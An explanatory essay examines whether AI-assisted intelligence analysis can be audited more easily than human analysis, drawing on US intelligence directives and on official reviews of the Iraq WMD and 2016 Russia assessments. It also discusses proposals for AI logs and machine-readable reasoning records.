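# Whether AI-assisted analysis can make intelligence easier to audit than human analysis

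## What it means to audit an intelligence assessment

An intelligence assessment is a written judgement about something a government cannot easily observe, such as a rival's military plans or the stability of a foreign regime. Intelligence services write assessments from secret and public sources, and most officials who read the assessments never see those sources. In an audit, someone other than the author later checks how the assessment was produced and whether its sources support it.

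Intelligence services have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to search, summarise and draft, and people who work on intelligence disagree about how this affects audits. Some expect audits to become easier because software can record every search it runs and every document it opens, which human analysts have often not done. Others reply that nobody can fully interpret the calculations AI models use to produce their answers, so even a perfect record of the inputs and outputs would not explain how a model got from one to the other.

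### From raw reports to finished intelligence

In *AI and Expertise*, an essay for the Central Intelligence Agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another country's foreign policy meetings, and a military planner cannot walk up to an enemy's missile launchers. Intelligence officers therefore recruit people with access to the meetings, photograph the launchers from space and intercept messages.

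This work produces raw reports, each recording what one source provided. An analyst reads reports from many sources, usually alongside diplomatic cables, news and commercial data, then decides how much weight each deserves and drafts a judgement. Colleagues and managers review the draft before the agency sends it out. The result, called finished intelligence, is an assessment for decision-makers that may compress hundreds of raw reports into a few pages.

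In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, sets the rules for this last stage in numbered directives. Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, timely, free of political influence and informed by all available sources. It also sets nine tradecraft standards, under which analysts should:

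1. Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods behind a judgement.
2. Express the uncertainty of major judgements and explain where it comes from.
3. Keep information from sources apart from their own assumptions and judgements.
4. Assess plausible alternative explanations and outcomes.
5. Address what the reader needs to know and what follows from it.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
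7. Explain whether a judgement changes or repeats earlier ones.
8. Make the most accurate judgements the information allows.
9. Use charts, maps and other visual material where it helps.

Some analytic standards give exact instructions. An analyst who writes "likely" or "probably" must mean a chance of 55 to 80 per cent, and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 per cent. Confidence is separate from likelihood. It concerns the strength of the evidence and logic, and analysts may not state both in the same sentence. Analysts should also state any linchpin assumption, a premise without which the judgement fails, and explain how the judgement would change if it is wrong.

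Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add an endnote whenever the text cites a source directly, or when a judgement, an alternative hypothesis or a confidence level depends on one. The endnote must identify who produced the information and when, and include an identifier precise enough for a reader with the right access to find the original. Analysts also describe what affects a source's quality, such as its access, its motives or the age of its information. A summary of the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together is "strongly encouraged" but not required.

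The same directive limits what an auditor can learn from the endnotes. Under it, analysts should avoid "exhaustive source listings". They may add references for background or further reading, but not solely to show how widely they searched. If a source might disappear, such as a web page or a phone call, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. If an assessment states how long it remains valid, the agency must keep the source information for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. Public versions include no sourcing.

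Both directives date from 2015, but ODNI has since amended Directive 203 to strengthen the office that hears analysts' complaints and to require yearly training. *IC Analytic Standards*, the official public summary, dates the latest approval to June 2023 ("IC" stands for Intelligence Community, the US intelligence agencies). ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes both directives, with a notice that all such policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction".

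### Who checks

Under Directive 203, every agency has a programme to evaluate its finished intelligence, and ODNI runs another across all agencies. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, ODNI evaluates hundreds of products, sends a confidential survey to thousands of analysts and managers each year, interviews hundreds of senior readers, and reports the results to Congress. Outsiders can read the standards but have had trouble finding out how reviewers score products against them. Van Gelder (2019) noted in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* that the document describing the scale did not appear to be public.

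An analyst who thinks a superior has distorted a judgement to suit a policy can go to an ombuds, an independent official who hears such complaints. Analysts outside ODNI must normally try their own agency's procedures before going to ODNI's ombuds, unless they believe those procedures would not keep their complaint confidential. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government bodies, can examine the system as a whole. In March 2023, for example, the Defense Intelligence Agency's inspector general reported on whether the agency had designed, carried out and overseen its tradecraft programmes in line with Directive 203, and made one recommendation (DIA OIG, 2023).

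These checks vary in depth. ODNI chooses regions or subjects for review each year, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's inspector general looked at programmes. Both are much broader than checking a particular sentence against the raw reports behind it. Legislatures and special commissions have done that after conspicuous failures, such as US agencies' wrong judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. By then the analysts may have changed jobs and forgotten what they read, so the auditor depends heavily on what they wrote down.

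### Four questions for an auditor

Suppose an analyst writes this about an invented country:

> Norvia will probably resume building warships at the Veda shipyard within six months. Satellite images from March show two new heavy cranes, and a contractor reports that managers are hiring welders. This judgement assumes that the navy keeps the budget it announced in January.

Each of the two pieces of evidence has an endnote. An auditor who reads the paragraph a year later has four questions to answer.

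1. *What did the author consult, and what did they leave out?* The endnotes lead to an imagery report and the contractor's report. They give no hint that the analyst searched only under the yard's current name, or that the analyst read a third report, about a contract to build civilian ferries, and set it aside.
2. *Does each statement match its source?* The auditor opens the contractor's report and finds that managers had only asked for permission to hire. The sentence about hiring is therefore not supported: its cited source does not say what the sentence says.
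3. *Which assumptions carry the judgement?* The analyst stated the one about the budget. The paragraph also rests on an unstated premise, that the cranes are for warships and not for ferries.
4. *What produced the judgement, and what would have changed it?* Perhaps the cranes persuaded the analyst. Perhaps the analyst had forecast the same thing a year earlier and disliked the thought of reversing, or a manager turned "might" into "will probably" on the last afternoon.

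The directives help with some of these more than others. Endnotes make it fairly easy to compare a statement with its source, provided the auditor has the clearance to open it. The duty to state linchpin assumptions covers the budget but does little about a premise the analyst never noticed. ODNI also expects analysts to acknowledge significant contrary information, so the ferry contract should have appeared if the analyst thought it significant, but the auditor cannot know whether they did. Directive 203 asks authors to make clear how new information or different reasoning led them to a judgement. This gives the auditor the author's own account, which may leave out the manager's edit even if it is sincere.

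One way to check such an account is a source-removal test, which repeats the analysis without one source or group of sources to see whether the judgement changes. If "probably" becomes "unlikely" without the contractor's report, the judgement depended on that report more than its place in the paragraph suggests. A human analyst who has already read the report will struggle to repeat the analysis faithfully without it, because they can't forget its contents at will.

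Anyone who claims that AI makes intelligence easier or harder to audit should therefore specify which audit question they mean, because a system could list everything it searched and still misquote much of it.

Auditability is also separate from accuracy, which is one of the nine tradecraft standards. If a banking crisis empties Norvia's treasury and the yard stays idle, the forecast was wrong, but with good records an auditor can still retrace every step and may conclude that the analyst reasoned well from what was available. If a colleague wrote the same first sentence on a hunch, kept no notes, and turned out to be right, nobody could check how the colleague reached that judgement or tell whether to trust the next one.

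The difference between auditable and explainable is easier to miss. An explanation is an account of how a person or a system reached an answer. It can be clear and plausible without being faithful, that is, without reflecting what actually produced the answer. The analyst who points to the cranes, when the judgement actually came from last year's forecast, has given an unfaithful explanation, perhaps without knowing it. An auditor can also learn a good deal from something nobody can explain. For example, a source-removal test shows that a report affected the judgement even if the steps between them remain obscure.

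### Language models and logs

Most of the AI tools at issue contain a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The model takes a stretch of text and calculates the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Numbers called weights determine these calculations, and a large model has many billions of them. A training process adjusts the weights automatically, over vast quantities of text, until the model's predictions improve, so programmers don't write them by hand.

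The prompt is the text that someone gives the model at the start, which may include a question, style instructions, and whole documents. Because the model's training text ends at some date and would not normally include last week's secret reporting, many systems add a retrieval step, in which software searches a database and selects documents for the model to read before it answers. If retrieval misses the report on Norvia's ferry contract, the model has only its training to draw on for that point.

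A log is a record of queries, sources, model outputs and human edits that software makes automatically as the work happens. If the Norvia analyst had used an AI system that kept a log, it might show the search terms, the eight reports that retrieval selected, the full prompt, the model's first draft and the moment a manager changed "might" to "will probably". An auditor would find the ferry report within minutes. The log would not, on its own, show why the model counted the cranes more heavily than the ferries, because that happened in the model's calculations. The weights used in those calculations are the same for every question, so they hold no record of how the model handled this one.

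ODNI has begun to write such details into its citation rules. In December 2024 it issued a standard under Directive 206 for public and commercial data, and Federal News Network reported that it also covers how to cite AI-generated reporting and generative AI systems. *Sourcing for OSINT*, Pangea Research's guide for practitioners of open-source intelligence (OSINT), which draws on public and commercial information, explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source. The analyst has to give enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed, which depends on the model version, its settings and the prompt wording.

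### What agencies do now

Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires the agencies' AI to be "auditable for performance and compliance", and requires each agency to audit it periodically. These audits examine the AI system, so a summarising tool could pass with a low average error rate even if an auditor of the Norvia paragraph could not find out where one sentence came from. Other clauses apply more directly to individual assessments. Agencies must maintain traceability between AI inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable", and must design AI, where relevant, so that staff can still meet Directives 203 and 206. Staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and recipients should be told when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it.

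The CIA has moved from experiments with AI towards routine use. In a speech on 9 April 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he also said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and planned to put AI "coworkers" into its analysis platforms to help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he added. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, within a decade.

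A tool that compares drafts with the standards would be directly relevant to audits, but how much it could check depends on which documents it can read. Software that sees only the draft could flag that the Norvia paragraph considers no alternative explanation for the cranes. It would also need the contractor's report to catch the mistake about the welders, and it is unclear from the published accounts of the speech whether the coworkers would have such access.

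Those accounts also differ on how much people contributed to the first AI-generated report. Defense One says the agency used AI to generate it, which could still mean that a person chose the sources beforehand and corrected the text afterwards. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the stronger claim in its title, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico's reporting, uses the phrase "fully autonomous". None of them identifies the report's subject, the model, the source documents or anyone who checked the report against those documents. As a result, none of the four audit questions can be answered from the public record for the best-known example of AI-generated intelligence.

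The agency's leaders have since pressed for speed. "We have to move fast," its director, John Ratcliffe, said in mid-2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, goes further in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, warning that the agencies may become obsolete unless they radically change how they work. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, is more uneasy. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, he argues that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that these pressures rarely show up as immediate errors. If he is right, an auditor who looks for one faulty step may find none.

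A fair comparison sets AI-assisted analysis as agencies and companies build it against human analysis as people practise it, without assuming that analysts footnote every doubt or that every component of an AI pipeline keeps perfect records. Human practice does not always live up to the directives. In ODNI's 2021–22 survey of analysts and managers, 13 per cent of respondents across the agencies said they were not empowered to uphold the principles of Directive 203, and 17 per cent said their organisation did not encourage them to raise concerns about it. There is no comparable survey for AI systems, and the CIA has published little about its own, so most of the evidence has to come from systems and experiments outside the agencies.

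## What reviews of human analysis have found

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They set this out in a National Intelligence Estimate, a document that gives their joint view of a subject. After a US-led coalition invaded Iraq in March 2003, a search team called the Iraq Survey Group found no biological weapons stocks, no substantial chemical stocks, and no attempt to restart the nuclear programme after 1991.

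Three official reviews examined what had gone wrong. The US Senate's intelligence committee and a British committee under Lord Butler, a veteran civil servant, both reported in July 2004. The WMD (weapons of mass destruction) Commission reported to President George W. Bush in 2005.

The reviewers found that analysts had left some weaknesses unrecorded. In other cases, someone had written down doubts but never passed them to the people relying on the judgement, or the right analysts had read the evidence and dismissed it. A system that records its own work would help most where analysts wrote nothing down, and would help little where they had already read a warning and explained it away.

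### What the reviewers could see

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes how the committee's staff, many of them former intelligence analysts, spent a year checking whether source reports supported the judgements in the assessments. They started with about 15,000 pages of assessments and source reports, made almost 100 requests for more material, received over 30,000 pages in reply and interviewed more than 200 people. They also asked for intelligence that contradicted the estimate, and tried to disregard post-war discoveries until they had finished with the pre-war documents.

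The White House refused to give the committee the relevant President's Daily Briefs, the short articles that intelligence officers present to the president each morning. The committee therefore could not fully determine whether the agencies had passed their judgements on properly. The WMD Commission did see such articles. *Case Study*, its chapter on Iraq, concluded that the headlines left no room for doubt. A run of articles on one topic also gave the impression that the reports had been confirmed, even when they all came from the same source.

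### Judgements built on earlier judgements

The agencies produced the estimate in less than three weeks. The official in charge received his instructions by 12 September 2002, circulated a draft on 23 September and held a single all-day meeting with analysts two days later. The heads of the agencies approved the text on 1 October. To save time, the drafters took language from existing papers, and they skipped the usual review by outside experts. A senior official told the Senate committee that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus", because nobody held a different view.

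Reusing old papers encouraged layering, in which analysts build a new judgement on earlier ones without carrying their caveats forward. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accepted that analysts must often build on earlier work. It objected when they left out the accumulated uncertainty. The claim that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons came from a chain of four steps:

1. Satellite images showed a distinctive kind of tanker truck, which analysts called the Samarra type, at suspected weapons sites.
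2. Iraq had used such trucks to move chemical weapons in the 1980s and during the 1991 Gulf War, so analysts took their presence as a sign of chemical weapons.
3. The trucks appeared often enough to suggest that Iraq had already distributed chemical weapons to its forces.
4. To have done that, analysts reasoned, Iraq must have restarted production within the past year.

Doubt accumulates in such a chain. If steps 2, 3 and 4 each had an 80 per cent chance of being right, provided the step before was right, the chance that all three hold would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. Unless other evidence supported the conclusion, that would be too low to count as "likely" under today's Directive 203.

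Step 2 was the weak point. The WMD Commission said analysts should have considered that the trucks might carry water or fight fires, and that the shipments might involve ordinary munitions. After the war, imagery specialists re-examined one of the most suspicious sites with help from inspections and interviews, and concluded that the activity there was conventional maintenance and supply work.

This was a failure on the third audit question, which assumptions the judgement depends on. The link between trucks and chemical weapons was a linchpin assumption, but the estimate's readers could not see how much depended on it. The same was true of the figure of 100 to 500 tonnes for Iraq's chemical agents, which analysts had based largely on gaps in Iraq's past accounts of its weapons and on what its factories could produce. The drafters admitted having "little specific information" about the stockpile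 but did not explain where the figures came from.

Another problem was a change in satellite coverage. Analysts believed that truck activity had increased from March 2002, when the United States began photographing Baghdad and suspected weapons sites more often. Some of the increase may have come from the extra pictures. Satellites had not regularly photographed one of the key sites before, so nobody could compare the new activity with an earlier level. The agencies had a record of the change in coverage and the collectors knew about it, but some analysts were not told.

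Analysts also let uncertain conclusions about one subject shape their conclusions about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had little left. They changed direction after receiving reports, nearly all from one man, of hidden biological weapons laboratories. They reasoned that a country concealing one kind of weapon was probably concealing the other.

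### The source called Curveball

Curveball was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer whom the National Security Archive (2007) identifies as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile units. That service would not let US officers question him. It passed its debriefings to the Defense HUMINT Service, the US Defense Department's human intelligence branch, which sent almost 100 reports to other agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. Defense HUMINT Service officials told investigators that they regarded their service as a "conduit" with no duty to check whether he was truthful.

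In the estimate, the agencies attributed the claim about mobile units to "multiple sensitive sources". Besides Curveball, three people had mentioned such units, but each had supplied only one report, and one of the three was already a known fabricator. The drafters also called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would think he was reliable. An auditor checking the statements against their sources would have found that the number of sources was literally correct but that the statements gave a false impression.

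The WMD Commission traced several warnings, and they failed in different ways:

- *May 2000.* A US officer met Curveball for a medical test and noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English. The foreign service had earlier said that he spoke none. The officer told CIA colleagues informally, and someone put the concern about drinking into an email to senior managers only in February 2003.
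- *2001.* Satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile units took. Analysts set this aside because it didn't fit the rest of his account, and suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites.
- *April 2002.* Another foreign service wrote that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it still believed much of his reporting. CIA analysts saw the message and kept their confidence in him.
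- *Autumn 2002.* A representative of the service that handled Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that he was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, according to the division chief.

The wall is the clearest example of evidence that analysts recorded and then discounted. It was contrary information, so it bears on the first audit question, and a log of every image the analysts opened would have shown that they had it. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so the analysts could attribute almost any missing or contradictory evidence to deception.

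The lunchtime warning failed for another reason. The operations officers who doubted Curveball did not know how much the analysts relied on him. The division chief said that he passed the warning to three offices but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed that the agencies had plenty of other reporting on the subject.

An assistant to the CIA's deputy director told the commission that when he called a meeting in December 2002, he understood that without Curveball, the biological weapons judgement had one other human source behind it, "but not much more". In effect, he had done a source-removal test in his head. He nevertheless trusted the analyst who defended Curveball, and he played down the objections in his written summary of the meeting. The summary began with reasons to believe Curveball and mentioned only near the end that the foreign service might be lowering its opinion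 of him.

The WMD Commission concluded that criticism of Curveball became less pointed when officials wrote it down and as it moved up the CIA. A complete file of summaries and memos can therefore understate the criticism people voiced in conversation. Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims about mobile laboratories in a speech to the United Nations on 5 February 2003. The Commission found no evidence that CIA leaders had told him of the doubts.

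Curveball's account was gradually discredited after the war. He had described a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but travel records showed that he was outside Iraq at the time. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, concluded that he had invented the story, and withdrew his reports that May.

### A warning separate from the report

One of the three people who seemed to confirm Curveball's story had links to the Iraqi National Congress, an opposition group. Early in 2002 he told the Defense HUMINT Service that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories. The CIA and a foreign intelligence service soon judged that he was making things up, and in May 2002 Defense HUMINT issued a fabrication notice, a formal warning that a source has invented information.

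Defense HUMINT did not withdraw the original report or attach the notice to it electronically. Analysts who found the report had to remember that a notice existed and recognise that it applied to this source, which was not always obvious from the report. Analysts began using the source's information again in July 2002, and it appeared in the October estimate and then in Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech, but did not realise that the passage under discussion came from the source his service had discredited.

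This was a failure to pass on something the agencies had already recorded. It also shows a limit of source checks. An auditor who opened the report behind the sentence in the estimate would have found that it supported the claim, even though the source was lying. Only the first audit question, about what the authors consulted and left out, would have led to the fabrication notice.

The WMD Commission found that Defense HUMINT had since begun reissuing such reports with the warning attached, but that the agencies still had no electronic way to track which finished assessments had used which reports. Later rules on endnotes only partly solved this problem. An endnote identifies a raw report that an assessment used, but someone who withdraws a report needs to find every assessment that used it. Software might make that search easier.

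A source check can also fail because nobody examines the source. In October 2002 the CIA received documents that supposedly recorded a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. There were already doubts about the sale, but the CIA went months without assessing whether the documents were genuine. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, identified them as forgeries soon after it received copies. One document described a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

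### Premises that nobody wrote down

Some of the most important influences on the estimate were not recorded in any file. Analysts told the WMD Commission that they had leaned towards worst-case assumptions because US troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. Readers of the estimate could not know this, although the analysts could have disclosed it. In a paper on links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, the CIA's counterterrorism analysts had told readers that they had deliberately taken an aggressive approach to connecting scraps of evidence.

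The deeper assumption was that Iraq still had illegal weapons and was hiding them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called this "group think", in which members of a group adjust their opinions to fit a presumed consensus. Collectors were told to find out where the weapons were and how many Iraq was making, but not whether they existed. Analysts tended to assume that sources who denied the programmes were lying or did not know about them. The agencies had formal methods for challenging assumptions, such as appointing a team to argue the opposite case, but the committee found no sign that anyone had used them on this question.

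Both American reviews found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. The commissioners based this partly on the analysts' denials, which were unanimous. Senator John Rockefeller, the Senate committee's vice-chairman, disagreed, pointing to the alarming public statements that senior officials were making before the intelligence arrived. "This is pressure, folks," he said, in remarks that the Carnegie Endowment (2004) quotes. The disagreement concerns the fourth audit question, what produced the judgement. An email ordering an analyst to change a sentence would be good evidence of pressure, but an auditor who finds no such email learns little about whether prevailing expectations influenced the analysts, especially if the analysts did not notice the influence.

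### Britain's Butler review

Lord Butler's committee found related problems in Britain. It examined assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which gives ministers an agreed view of secret intelligence. After the war, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) rechecked its human sources on Iraq. RFE/RL reported that the recheck cast doubt on a large number of them.

MI6 had also stopped Brian Jones and his team of technical specialists in defence intelligence from reading one report. The report came from a new source, and officials treated it as support for firm claims about Iraq's weapons. Butler's committee noted that few people in British intelligence outside Jones's team could have judged its reliability and significance. The information had been recorded, but the people who might have found the fault in it never saw it.

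The British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons in September 2002. The dossier drew on the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments but left out their warnings about how limited the intelligence was. Butler wrote that its language might have suggested "fuller and firmer intelligence" than there was. Readers could not have discovered the missing warnings without access to the secret assessments.

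After Butler reported, British officials added a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence to the front page of every assessment, so the caveats now appear beside the main judgements. *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a chapter of a later public inquiry into the war, includes Sir John Scarlett's evidence about the change. Scarlett had chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee in 2002. American analysts had put one important warning on page 13 of their estimate, after telling readers twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The warning was that they knew less about the programme than they had before the Gulf War.

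### Whether reviewers agree on the new standards

The US response included tradecraft standards, now part of Directive 203, that gave evaluators common criteria for judging analysts' work. NDU Press (2025) traces the standards to a reform law of December 2004, which followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Iraq errors.

Such criteria help an auditor only if different reviewers can apply them consistently. They should also capture what makes reasoning good and, ideally, lead to more accurate judgements. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people could use the criteria reliably, which the researchers said had been assumed but not tested. Raters independently scored intelligence reports against criteria from the directive, and the researchers compared the scores. They concluded that using the standards reliably requires combining several people's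 ratings instead of depending on one person's.

A standard formula shows why combining ratings helps. Let *r* be the share of the variation in individual scores that reflects real differences between the reports, with the rest coming from differences between raters and from chance. If *k* raters score every report and their errors are unrelated, the same share for their average score is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For example, if *r* were 0.4 (an invented value), the share would be about 0.67 with three raters and 0.84 with eight.

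The formula does not account for errors that all the raters share. If eight reviewers in 2002 had believed that Iraq was hiding weapons, they might have given the estimate similar scores and all missed its central assumption. Agreement makes a score a more dependable measure of whatever the raters are measuring, which may be the wrong thing.

The result from Marcoci and colleagues also affects comparisons between human and AI-assisted analysis. If one evaluator scores an AI-assisted draft higher than a human draft, the difference may come from the evaluator. A fair test would need several people to score both drafts, preferably without knowing which was which.

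Formal standards may also have drawbacks. *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, published by the national security news site The Cipher Brief, acknowledges the standards' value after Iraq but warns that the risk of over-correction and rigidity has grown as they have become administrative rules.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Another way to expose hidden assumptions is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method devised by Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer. The analyst makes a table with possible explanations across the top and evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well cannot help the analyst choose between them. The analyst looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it, then considers which items the conclusion depends on most.

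The method suits one of the central disputes about Iraq. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most US agencies believed that it wanted them for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The other explanation was artillery rockets:

| Evidence | Centrifuges | Rockets |
|---|---|---|
| The tubes could work in a centrifuge | Consistent | Little bearing |
| The tubes matched the size and material of rockets Iraq had declared in 1996 | Hard to explain | Consistent |
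| Iraq said the tubes were for rockets | Consistent, if Iraq was lying | Consistent |

CIA analysts gave great weight to the possibility in the first row and called Iraq's explanation a cover story. A table like this would have drawn attention to the second row, but an analyst could still have marked it "consistent" and written "deception" in the margin.

For a 2019 paper in *Applied Cognitive Psychology*, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without the method on a task where the researchers could calculate the probability of each answer. The analysts wrote down their reasoning as they worked. Those trained in the method did not follow all of its steps. The researchers found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, and signs that it might make judgements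 less consistent and less accurate.

Martha Whitesmith, a British intelligence scholar, tested a version of the method that the UK government taught its analysts. She found no evidence that it reduced either confirmation bias or the tendency to give information more or less weight depending on when it arrived.

These researchers studied bias and error, so their results do not rule out that a completed table makes an auditor's work easier. An outsider can see which explanations the analyst considered and challenge a particular cell. But if analysts skip steps, the table may not accurately show how they reached their answer. They might have decided first and filled it in afterwards, and the finished table would look the same.

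### The CIA reviews an assessment of Russia

In 2025 the CIA audited an intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election. US agencies had prepared the assessment at President Barack Obama's request. They judged that President Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the election and had "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in the second judgement, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, had moderate confidence.

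The reviewers, from the CIA's own analytic directorate, used internal emails from December 2016 to reconstruct the timetable and some of the arguments in detail. The main authors had less than a week to write a draft. Two senior leaders of the CIA centre responsible for Russia objected to the judgement that Putin had aspired to help Trump. The CIA's most senior analyst warned its director, John Brennan, against including anything from a dossier of unverified claims by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. The agencies added a summary of the dossier in a classified annex.

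The reviewers criticised the rushed schedule, the tight restrictions on who could see important intelligence and the unusually close involvement of agency heads. They thought moderate confidence would have been more appropriate for the disputed judgement, but they did not reject the assessment as a whole.

John Ratcliffe, the current director, went much further when he published the review, accusing Brennan and other former officials of manipulating intelligence. Brennan and James Clapper, who was Director of National Intelligence in 2016, reject this and say the dossier played no part in the assessment's conclusions. In 2020 the Senate's intelligence committee, with support from both parties, endorsed the assessment and found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts who wrote it. A report by Republican staff of the House intelligence committee, declassified in 2025, disputes the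 basis for the judgement about Putin's preference.

The emails are good evidence of who objected, when, and on what grounds, but weaker evidence of what persuaded the people who supported the judgement. The reviewers believed that mentioning the dossier beside the other evidence gave it undeserved weight, while Brennan and Clapper say that analysts reached their conclusions without it. The natural way to check would be to repeat the analysis without the dossier, but the analysts cannot forget it.

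### What auditors can recover from people

These cases also provide a good defence of human analysis, because people leave more evidence than critics sometimes suggest, including drafts, emails, messages to overseas stations, comments from other agencies and formal dissents. The Iraq estimate included several dissents alongside the majority view, so an auditor could see at once who had disagreed with whom. Air Force intelligence argued that Iraq's small drones were probably intended for something other than delivering biological weapons, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later judged that this view reflected the evidence more accurately than the majority's.

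Auditors can also question people about matters that no document mentions. Interviews revealed the worst-case thinking behind the Iraq estimate. They also revealed the purpose of a test that the CIA ran on the aluminium tubes without inviting the Department of Energy, whose experts knew the most about centrifuges. "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove," a CIA analyst told the Senate staff. Reviewers can then hold people responsible, as the Senate committee did when it blamed managers at every level for failing to challenge their analysts.

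But this kind of audit is slow and expensive, and few assessments receive it. The Senate committee had a legislature's authority, and it still spent a year reviewing tens of thousands of pages and interviewing 200 people to examine the intelligence on Iraq. An official who wants to check one paragraph of a routine assessment usually cannot do the same.

Witnesses also forget, and they may have reputations to protect. The division chief who had heard the warning about Curveball told the WMD Commission that George Tenet, then CIA director, phoned him at home the night before Powell's speech. The chief recalled telling Tenet that Curveball's reporting had problems. He said Tenet answered "yeah, yeah" and told him he was exhausted. Tenet agreed that he had called, but said it was to ask for a phone number and that they had not discussed Curveball. The commission reported both accounts and did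 not decide between them.

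## The case that machine-assisted analysis would be easier to audit

In April 2023, twenty years after the invasion of Iraq, former US intelligence officials considered how modern tools might have changed the pre-war analysis. Some of the benefits they listed in The Cipher Brief's *What AI Can – and Can't – Do for US Intelligence* (2023) concern speed, such as sorting more data than people can read. The benefit that matters most to an auditor concerns "our brain's black box". The officials used this phrase, which people usually apply to AI, to describe human analysts, whose reasons for a judgement are hard for anyone else to examine.

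They hoped that software could show how an analyst or a team weighs the main parts of an argument, so that colleagues could spot the gaps. Managers could follow how a team's view changed over time and might catch groupthink or layering before a judgement reached readers. Software that covered the archives would also continue to draw on old or restricted reports after an analyst changed jobs or lost access to them.

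The archive proposal addresses a real failure, since software could have displayed the pre-war fabrication notice beside the report it concerned. It would have helped less with the images of the wall on Curveball's route, which analysts had seen and dismissed. An auditor would need a record of how little weight the analysts gave those images, but the officials did not explain how software would obtain that record. The software could prompt analysts to enter a weight, or infer one from the documents they open and the sentences they write, but the two methods might give different results.

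The officials also wrote that AI could not yet plan or evaluate, but that was in the months after ChatGPT's release, and later systems have largely made this view outdated. Their concern about how questions are framed has held up better. They thought the 2002 estimate addressed what evidence there was that Iraq had such weapons, and that asking how confident the agencies were might have produced more careful judgements. AI cannot make sure that people ask the right question, although a log would at least record the one they asked.

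### A record in place of the report

In July 2026 The Cipher Brief published a more radical proposal from practitioners who build intelligence programmes. They would make the record of the reasoning the main product, instead of the finished report. They argue that a report mostly leaves out the alternatives an analyst considered and the biases they allowed for in a source. ODNI's sourcing rules also limit what a report records, since they instruct analysts to avoid exhaustive lists of sources.

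On this account, analysts compressed their work because nobody had time to record all of it. AI tools would take over much of the reading and sorting, freeing analysts to set the questions, examine the sources and decide how much each piece of evidence should count. The software would save those decisions in separate labelled fields that a computer can search, instead of in a paragraph. Readers could query the record through a chat program at any time. The practitioners compare this to a trading desk, where analysts revalue their positions all day as news arrives.

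Constant updating would complicate an audit in one respect. A minister who asks about Norvia on Monday and a colleague who asks on Thursday may get different answers, and the chat program may summarise either answer badly. The auditor would need to know which version of the analysis each of them drew on and the exact words each saw on the screen.

The practitioners make the narrow case for machine-assisted analysis, in which machines record analysts' judgements as they form them, and analysts still weigh the sources and evidence. In the broad case, machines do much of the analysis themselves. They choose and weigh the documents, draft the conclusion and leave a log.

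An auditor has to take less on trust with the narrow version. If a model only finds and copies out passages, the auditor can compare each passage with its source document and ask the analyst about everything else. The broad version saves more labour and could cover subjects that no analyst has time for, but the model then weighs the evidence internally.

In practice the two may be hard to tell apart. The same practitioners expect that enough recorded judgements will make it possible to generate predictions from the weights analysts gave to earlier evidence. Even if the software only suggests a weight and the analyst accepts it with a click, the record shows a human judgement that a machine largely made.

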